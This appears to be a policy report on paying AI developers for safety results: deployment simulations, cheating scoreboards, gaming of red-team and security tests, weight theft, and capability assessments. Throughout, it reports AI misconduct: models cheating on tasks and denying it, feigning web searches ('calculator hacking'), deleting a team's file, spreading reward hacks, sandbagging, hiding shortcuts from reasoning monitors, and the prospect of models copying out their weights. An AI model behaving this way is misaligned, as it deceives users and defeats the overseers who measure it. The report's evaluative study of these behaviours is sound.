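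Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated the last problem with a game in which a small model is told never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were much more effective than the others. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low. They found the same problem with toxic messages that real people had written, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

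They proposed training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But when they removed the restrictions that kept the training from raising risk, the forecast became more accurate while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A model that fails reliably is easy to forecast, so a payer should never reward a developer for accurate forecasts alone.

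Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable. In the password game, the score was based only on the first word of each reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first word, where the score could not detect it. The trained model leaked it in none. Training had made the model safer in this case, but showing that required a measurement that the training had not used.

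### Replaying real conversations

A red team deliberately picks unusual queries, so its success rate does not measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast that rate from real conversations. They took conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new model so that the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

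The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for the newest release, GPT-5.4, before looking at the outcomes. For the earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others, and a forecast based only on the previous model's rates would capture that too.

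A payer who wants to reward improvement needs to know whether a rate has gone up or down. Where a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7 of 13 (54%), barely better than chance. With only 13 cases, the simulation's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 64%, but the result is still serious evidence against paying on adversarial prompts alone.

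For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model (p = 0.66), though they were closer in 11 of 20 categories. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. When a rate changes little, the simulation's errors are larger than the change itself. Rates also varied during the life of a single model, typically by more than they differed between one model and the next. A bonus for a 10% improvement would therefore mostly reward luck.

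The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the simulation's setup and the one that serves real users. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a different system for generating replies, which they say they have since addressed. If the two setups had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation would also have revealed calculator hacking before it first reached the public in GPT-5.1. Models rarely take the conversations for tests, because the conversations are real.

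The Treasury could not run this test without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, which any outsider can use. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the simulation identified the better of two models only 64% of the time. A payer would have to choose between a weaker test it can run itself and a stronger one that relies on the developer's conversation data, and perhaps on the developer's graders.

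### Why frequent misbehavior is not catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of these 20 rates would provide little information about the risk of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it would is about 10%). But it would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

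As with near misses, one rare failure can matter more than many common ones. If each case of calculator hacking does $1 of harm to a user, the total is about 35 cents per thousand replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies and does $1 billion of damage causes an average of $100,000 of harm per thousand replies. Eliminating calculator hacking would therefore greatly reduce the count of misbehavior but barely change the expected harm.

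Reports from users show the same imbalance. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI model sorted them by severity, and nobody has verified the incidents. About 41% did no real damage, 38% caused losses that the user could recover, and 3.4% were severe. A developer could therefore eliminate 79% of the reports without preventing any severe incidents. The most common complaint was that an agent did more than the user wanted (1,566 reports). Agents modifying themselves (24 reports) and hidden backdoors (15) are closer to the failures that a payer worried about loss of control wants to prevent, but they were much rarer. The collection also omits failures that users didn't notice.

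### What if someone paid on a scoreboard?

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, is therefore attractive to anyone who wants to base payments on an outside measurement. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

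| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If the Treasury paid $1 million for every percentage point by which a model scored below 20%, OpenAI would collect $19.2 million for Astra without doing anything new. Eliminating the remaining cheating would earn it only $800,000 more. If the Treasury paid for improvement instead, the largest payments would go to the developers with the worst records. Google could claim $54.8 million for replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon, which it might have done anyway.

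The differences near the top can also depend on a single scenario. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could reflect one bad scenario or a slight tendency to cheat in all of them. The Treasury's scheme would pay $4 million for fixing a single bad scenario, even if the model still cheated on similar tasks elsewhere.

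Other tests produce very different rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 such tasks, and all but one cheated. Of the runs that passed, 37.1% involved cheating, and these made up about 15% of all runs. A developer negotiating with the Treasury would prefer the second figure, though both describe the same behavior. The tracker may therefore be better for ranking models on a particular set of tasks than for estimating how often they cheat in general.

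### Gaming a red-team score

The Treasury's two obvious defenses against gaming are hidden tests and a requirement that the model remain useful. Each prevents a different kind of gaming, but together they don't prevent every kind.

| How a developer games the score | Do hidden tests prevent it? | Does a usefulness requirement prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching known cases | Mostly | No |
| Refusing everything | No | Yes |
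| Choosing friendly testers | No | No |
| Limiting the scope | No | No |

A developer can easily patch a model by blocking the exact prompts on a red team's list without fixing the weakness behind them. Gray Swan keeps its test cases private to keep them out of training data. But when a tester sends a case to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can keep a copy, so each case may work as a hidden test only once. The Treasury would need new cases each year, or a copy of the model to run on the testers' own machines.

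The new cases should include new kinds of failure as well as new wordings. When Kouremetis gave models increasingly stern instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the computer system that ran the test. A grader that only checked for web searches would have overstated the improvement. The instructions made four of the models cheat more often.

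A model that refuses every request never helps with a chemical weapon, and an agent that gives up on every task never cheats, even when the test cases are hidden. The Treasury could pay Tarn only if its model still completes, say, 95% of the legitimate tasks that last year's model could do. These should include harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about storing cleaning products safely, because overcautious models are most likely to refuse those. The legitimate tasks would also have to be hidden, or Tarn could train the model to help with them and refuse everything else.

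For agents, the Treasury could combine both aims by counting only tasks that the model completes honestly. In Kouremetis's tests, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Neither cheating nor giving up would raise an agent's score on this measure. But a more capable model would also score higher, so a bonus based on the measure would partly subsidize capability. Using it as a minimum requirement is safer than basing payments on it.

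A developer that can choose its own testers may not need to game the test. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organizations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment rules do not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot stop testers from worrying that they will lose access to a developer's models if they write a harsh report.

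Evaluators can also have indirect financial ties to developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. These donations do not show that its findings are biased, and most developers' own tests involve much closer ties. But if millions of dollars depended on a score, the Treasury should choose and pay the testers, and Tarn should not be able to reject any of them.

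Limiting a test's scope is harder to detect, because every result within the agreed scope can be accurate. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT left out business customers, conversations with attached files and Codex, its coding agent. The researchers gave practical and privacy reasons and ran a separate experiment on their own employees' use of Codex. A developer hoping to earn a bonus could use similar exclusions to keep its riskiest products out of the test.

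Tests of single agents can also miss what happens when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Tarn could therefore earn a good score by having an agent tested alone, then sell it mainly for use in teams.

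The Treasury should cover all of a developer's models, weighting each by how much customers use it. Three of Google's models cheated in 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8% of runs on the cheating test, so a payment based on one model would depend heavily on which one Google submitted. If customers sent 90% of their work to the model with the highest rate and 10% to the one with the lowest, the weighted score would be 57.3%.

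## Tests of a developer's own security

A language model consists mainly of a huge file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. A thief with Tarn's file and enough computers can run the model without Tarn's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing without having to trick it. The thief also avoids the cost of training. RAND's report on protecting weights (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to process 750 words with a finished model.

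In a security test, hired testers try to break into a developer's systems. The test measures the risk that outsiders or disloyal employees will steal a powerful model or tamper with it, for instance by planting a hidden instruction in a model that hospitals use. It does not measure the risk that a model will misbehave under its owner's control, so Tarn could keep out every intruder and still run an agent that wipes a customer's database.

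A security test also covers some of the risk that a model escapes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) points out that protecting weights also helps to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and Anthropic now counts its own models among the possible threats to its systems. But the test doesn't measure harm that a model does with access its owner gave it.

A developer that publishes its weights has no secret weights left to steal, so it should not collect a bonus for guarding them. Guarding weights also does little to protect a developer's know-how, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

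### How a test runs

The Treasury and Tarn first agree on an objective. A sensible one is to copy a decoy file of meaningless numbers stored on the same servers as the real weights, or to change a number in it. The decoy should be as big as the real file, because larger files take longer to steal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems among the company's main controls. If Tarn's weights take up two terabytes and its network lets out 10 megabits per second, copying a one-megabyte decoy would take under a second, but copying the weights would take about 18 days, during which the defenders may notice.

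They also have to decide which networks, buildings, suppliers and employees the testers may attack, and who at Tarn will know about the test in advance. Then they set the attackers' resources, including people, time, money, tools and any starting access. For its middle level of security, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to designs and source code. This much support is reasonable because a determined attacker may have spent more time studying a system than its developers did.

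The testers look for a way in, such as an unpatched server, and work towards the decoy while logging every step. Their report describes how far they got, what route they took, how long it took, and whether and when the defenders noticed. Tarn then fixes the problems and the testers try again.

### Four results to pay on

| Result | What it shows | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether one team reached the objective | Agree to a weak team or a short test |
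| Attackers' time or cost | How hard the objective was to reach | Strengthen only the likely route |
| Time until defenders notice | Whether Tarn could interrupt an attack | Put extra staff on watch that week |
| Time to repair | How fast Tarn reacts once it knows | Close one hole and declare the job done |

Passing a test in which a team tries to steal a decoy is weak evidence of good security. Suppose a well-defended developer would stop the team nine times in ten, and a poorly defended one six times in ten. A pass then raises the odds that the developer is well defended by a factor of only 1.5. The time the team takes to steal the decoy is more informative, because a developer that loses it in three days is less secure than one that loses it in sixty. If the team runs out of money first, the payer learns only a lower bound on that time.

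Attack cost is also a weaker measure of security when the attacker is a government. RAND explains that states build tools once and use them many times, so each additional attack costs them far less than the full price of developing the tools. A $5 million tool used on 50 targets costs $100,000 per target.

Detection time probably reveals the most per test, as long as the defenders do not know the test is coming. An attack takes many steps, and each gives the defenders another chance to notice. Good detection may also catch attacks that the testers never thought of. The security writer Winn Schwartau put the relationship between these times in a simple formula in the 1990s. A defense works if

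P > D + R,

where P is the time attackers need to reach their objective, D is the time until the defenders notice them, and R is the time it then takes to shut them out. Say attackers need 20 days at Tarn, which notices them after 12 and shuts them out in three. At Heron they need 40 days, but Heron takes 60 to notice. A payer who looked only at attack time would reward Heron, which loses its model.

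Repair time is the easiest result to stage, and it can look excellent even when detection is poor. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. It cut off their access within 90 minutes, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of that name. But the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though they never reached the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic found out from an outside tip.

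Real incidents like this one show how long a developer takes to detect a breach outside a staged test. Fortune reported that OpenAI took a week to detect the Hugging Face break-in. As with near misses, a payer should record these detection times but not deduct money for them.

### RAND's scale of attackers

A test result means little unless the payer knows what kind of attacker the testers imitated. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, each by the attackers that a system at that level could probably withstand.

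| Level | Attackers withstood | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Internal reviews |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Outside reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Elite outside team, insider scenarios |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Repeated attempts to extract the weights, testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
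| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for unknown flaws |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The experts largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged level 5 impossible to reach in 2024. Work on level 5 has continued, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents a first set of requirements.

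The scale lets a payer state which attackers it is paying Tarn to stop. The payer should not average scores across parts of the company. If Tarn has level 4 defenses around its main servers but a forgotten copy of the weights on a level 2 server, Tarn is at level 2, because thieves will take that copy.

RAND also lists the security measures it would expect at each level, but warns that the list is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Paying a developer for each measure on the list would also reward effort rather than results.

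Testing is less convincing at the higher RAND security levels. A good commercial team can imitate a criminal syndicate, but not a state that has a stock of unknown software flaws and can plant its own people on the developer's staff. If the commercial team fails to break in, that is some evidence that the developer meets level 3, but very little that it meets level 5. Because RAND's levels cover only theft, a payer worried about tampering has to test for it separately.

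### Where developers say they stand

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. In May 2025, it activated a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, for its most capable model. That month it also narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Its February 2026 report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. It also excludes states that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with similar abilities. Since RAND's level 3 includes insiders, Anthropic's stated aim falls somewhat short of that level. By August, according to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic was saying that no frontier developer could withstand the most capable state attackers.

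*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy, recommends RAND's security level 4 for the industry. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now makes some of its security commitments conditional on other developers matching them.

Google recommends security levels for its models but doesn't disclose which level it has reached. It recommends "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 once models have substantially sped up AI research, and level 4 once they could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. Google concedes that states might want a model that is good at hacking, but judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much. It may accept a lower level if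 that level matches the protection other developers give similar models.

OpenAI describes its security measures but does not say what level of security they meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of model weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not place the company on RAND's scale of security levels.

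Developers have mostly checked their own security. Google says its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, but its framework gives no results, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test Astra's capabilities, which is different from testing whether somebody could steal it. Anthropic has tried to align its program with general standards such as ISO 27001, which mainly concern how a company manages security.

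In the closest thing to an outside test, a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. No outsider appears to have published the result of an attempt to steal weights from any of these three companies. A payer would therefore need to run its own test before it could reward improvement.

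### Why a good result expires

Suppose that last year a team with $1 million failed to steal Tarn's decoy, and that the theft would have cost $4 million. If AI then makes every part of the attack ten times cheaper and Tarn changes nothing, the same theft costs $400,000, and a team with $1 million should succeed. Last year's pass now shows only that Tarn can withstand an attack costing $100,000 at today's prices, and many more criminals can afford $100,000 than $1 million.

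If the cost falls tenfold over a year at a steady rate, it halves about every 3.6 months. A $1 million pass would be worth about $560,000 after three months and $320,000 after six, so an annual certificate would be badly out of date for most of the year.

The tenfold fall is an illustration, but AI has started to do some of the expensive work. In 2024, RAND gave $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop a way to take control of a computer through the Chrome browser. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI did not say what this cost.

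Tarn can use the same tools to find its own flaws, so attacks on it could also become more expensive. But in April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

The Treasury should therefore define the test in terms of a current attacker, such as a criminal group with $1 million and the best AI tools available in the month of the test. It could pay in quarterly installments and retest early if a new model made hacking much cheaper. If it paid Tarn for three years based on one test, Tarn would lose its reason to keep up with attackers.

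### Gaming a security test

Cyber insurers learned that a company's own account of its security may be unreliable. For years they set prices largely from questionnaires. When ransomware losses jumped around 2020, they raised premiums sharply and began to require particular controls, such as a second proof of identity at login, but they often still relied on customers to report whether they had them. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a US electronics manufacturer, alleging that it had claimed to use this login protection much more widely than it did, and the two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. Many insurers now scan customers' internet-facing systems themselves. Trout cites critics who found that insurers in various markets had underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-checking. Cyber insurers could at least use thousands of claims to correct their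 prices, whereas a payer worried about the theft of a frontier model has almost none.

An outside test removes the need to rely on Tarn's word, but Tarn can still keep its weak systems out of scope, even without meaning to. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Two months later, the contractors got their key through one of those platforms. A test limited to the systems in the February report would have missed that platform.

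Scope also affects detection times. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company's monitors sampled 25% of the riskier actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of the internal traffic in which its cyber incidents occurred. If the monitors sample at random, they have a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten suspicious actions in an attack at the first rate, and a 2% chance at the second. Tarn could therefore appear vigilant by sending the testers to the areas it monitors most closely.

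If Tarn knows the date of a two-week test in advance, it can switch off old servers, suspend employees' access and put its best people on the night shift. It can then undo all this for the other 50 weeks of the year.

A developer can also fix only the flaws that the testers found. The Treasury can estimate how many remain by hiring two teams that don't talk to each other. Suppose the first team finds eight flaws, the second finds ten, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 20. The teams found 14 different ones, so about six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Since fixing all 14 would still leave these, the Treasury should pay more for removing the kind of access that made several flaws possible than for fixing flaws one at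 a time.

### Surprise tests and their dangers

The Treasury can prevent much of this by choosing the objective itself and testing at an unannounced time. It might pick the objective at random from a list that includes the newest model, the training data and a vendor's platform, and let the testers start at any time within six months. A few people at Tarn would know about the test so that they could stop it in an emergency.

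European financial regulators already require similar tests. Under EU rules that took effect in 2025, selected large firms must let testers attack their live systems for at least 12 weeks, at least once every three years, and only a small control group may know about the test. Such a test is expensive even when it goes well. If Tarn's defenders mistook it for a real theft and shut down a training cluster for two days, at $5 million a day, the false alarm would cost $10 million. A drastic reaction is plausible, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

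Surprise can put the testers at risk as well. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers whom the state's court administration had hired to break into a county courthouse at night, because nobody had told the county. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. At Tarn, it would be worse if employees who expect surprise tests dismissed a real attack as one, so the control group must be able to tell them quickly whether an attack is a test. Testers who use AI agents would also have to keep the agents within the agreed scope, which several developers failed to do in 2026.

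A successful test also produces instructions for stealing the model. The testers are suppliers with inside information, and the company itself has given them access. RAND lists both kinds of people among the ways that attackers reach weights. The Treasury could reduce the danger by receiving only the times and the result, while Tarn keeps the technical details.

Some attacks, such as the extortion and armed break-ins on RAND's list, are too dangerous or too cruel to test. No tester should threaten an engineer's family to see whether the engineer gives in, but the Treasury can assume that such a threat has worked and start the testers with that engineer's login. This also makes the test cheaper, because the testers don't have to spend weeks getting in.

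## Assessments of dangerous capabilities

A security test shows how hard it would be to steal Tarn's model. A capability assessment measures what the model can do, which affects how much damage a thief could do with it. Testers ask the model to do something dangerous in a safe setting, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. They usually switch off its safeguards first, because a thief could do the same.

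The result of such an assessment indicates how much harm is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose two developers, Tarn and Heron, have models that are equally good at hacking. Tarn sells access only to customers whose identity it has checked, and monitors what they do. Heron lets anyone download its model. Both models get the same score, although Heron's is much more likely to help a criminal.

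### Why a payer should not reward low scores

Suppose the Treasury pays Tarn $10 million if its model fails a hacking test. Tarn can earn the money by making sure the test is a bad one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

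If the testers had made only one attempt, they would most likely have recorded a failure. But a criminal who made five attempts would have had an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. As with red-teaming, Tarn could therefore profit from negotiating a shorter test.

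Tarn could also earn the bonus by building a weaker model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A model that is bad at hacking is therefore likely to be bad at work that customers pay for. Few developers would give up those customers for $10 million, so the Treasury would mostly be paying for bad tests.

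Payers should reward low scores only where a developer can remove a dangerous ability without damaging the others. That may be possible in biology. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models (which anyone can download) was an effective and selective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. A payer could reward a low score for such a model if testers first tried to retrain it.

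A high score is more useful because it can determine how much protection a developer must provide. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. When early tests of Astra could not rule out this level, OpenAI scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls before it had a definite answer. Tying protection to scores still gives the developer a reason to test badly, since protection costs money, so the payer's own testers should run the assessment.

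### How quickly a threshold ages

In April, AISI warned that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

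AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. Two models solved Zero Energy on every attempt when it was first used.

| Network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
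| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The results do not show that the models could defeat a well-defended company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. But a payer who had made Zero Energy the threshold in a three-year contract would have needed a new one almost immediately.

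When every strong model passes a test, the cost of passing can still provide some information. Constantin reports that the median successful attempt cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the newer model is more dangerous even though both have perfect scores.

Other tests still leave room for higher scores. The security-testing company Irregular has a set of challenges on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the "Easy" ones, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, so a payer could not assume from the labels that a model that failed the Easy challenges would also fail the Hard ones.

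Forecasts of when models will reach a threshold also go out of date. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded the projections. If models can now manage tasks of 2.5 hours and the Treasury sets its threshold at ten hours, it has 16 months to prepare on the first estimate and about nine on the second.

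A threshold can also become less useful once similar models are free to download. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once open-weight models match Tarn's older model, restricting access to it protects the public less, because criminals can use the open-weight models instead. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in ability.

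### Why the measurement is getting harder

Many safety researchers worry about models becoming good at AI research, because such models could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

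The full title of their report adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that human comparisons are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work. As a result, there are few very long tasks, and the estimates for the best models are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours but could plausibly have been from 5.3 to 66 hours.

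The result also depends on how the evaluator analyzes the data. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each variation of that analysis. The doubling time is more sensitive to which tasks are in the test. When METR (2026) updated its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

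If a payer tries to avoid these problems by paying for relative changes, such as each doubling of the horizon, it will pay the same amount for unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI capability has equal steps. If so, a payer can use a score to place a model in a broad band, but shouldn't set a price for each point.

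Tests may also overstate what models can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, because they are well specified and a computer can score the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare quite different kinds of data. A more direct sign is that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

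Anthropic's policy bases its threshold on the overall pace of progress rather than on benchmark scores. The company must respond when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it already had. Days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. If a payment had depended on the date, the payer and the company could have argued about it for months.

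Outsiders could not have settled the argument either. METR had access to internal data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and a payer who trusted METR might accept them, but could not check them.

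### Why a score may be too low

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and weak elicitation is the most common reason for a low score. Testers may allow too little computing, fail to provide the right tools or write poor instructions. AISI found that raising the limit on computing changed both how capable models appeared to be and how fast the best ones appeared to improve. A payer who compares results from two years must therefore keep the limit fixed or retest the old model under the new limit.

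A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) found that several models did worse on arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would lead their developer to remove the ability. This was an artificial test with an obvious cue. In a real assessment of GPT-5, evaluators reviewed the model's written reasoning with the help of AI and concluded that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). They also found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. Reviewing written reasoning works only if that reasoning is honest, and training can make it less so. In Google's accidental training run, for example, the model stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts.

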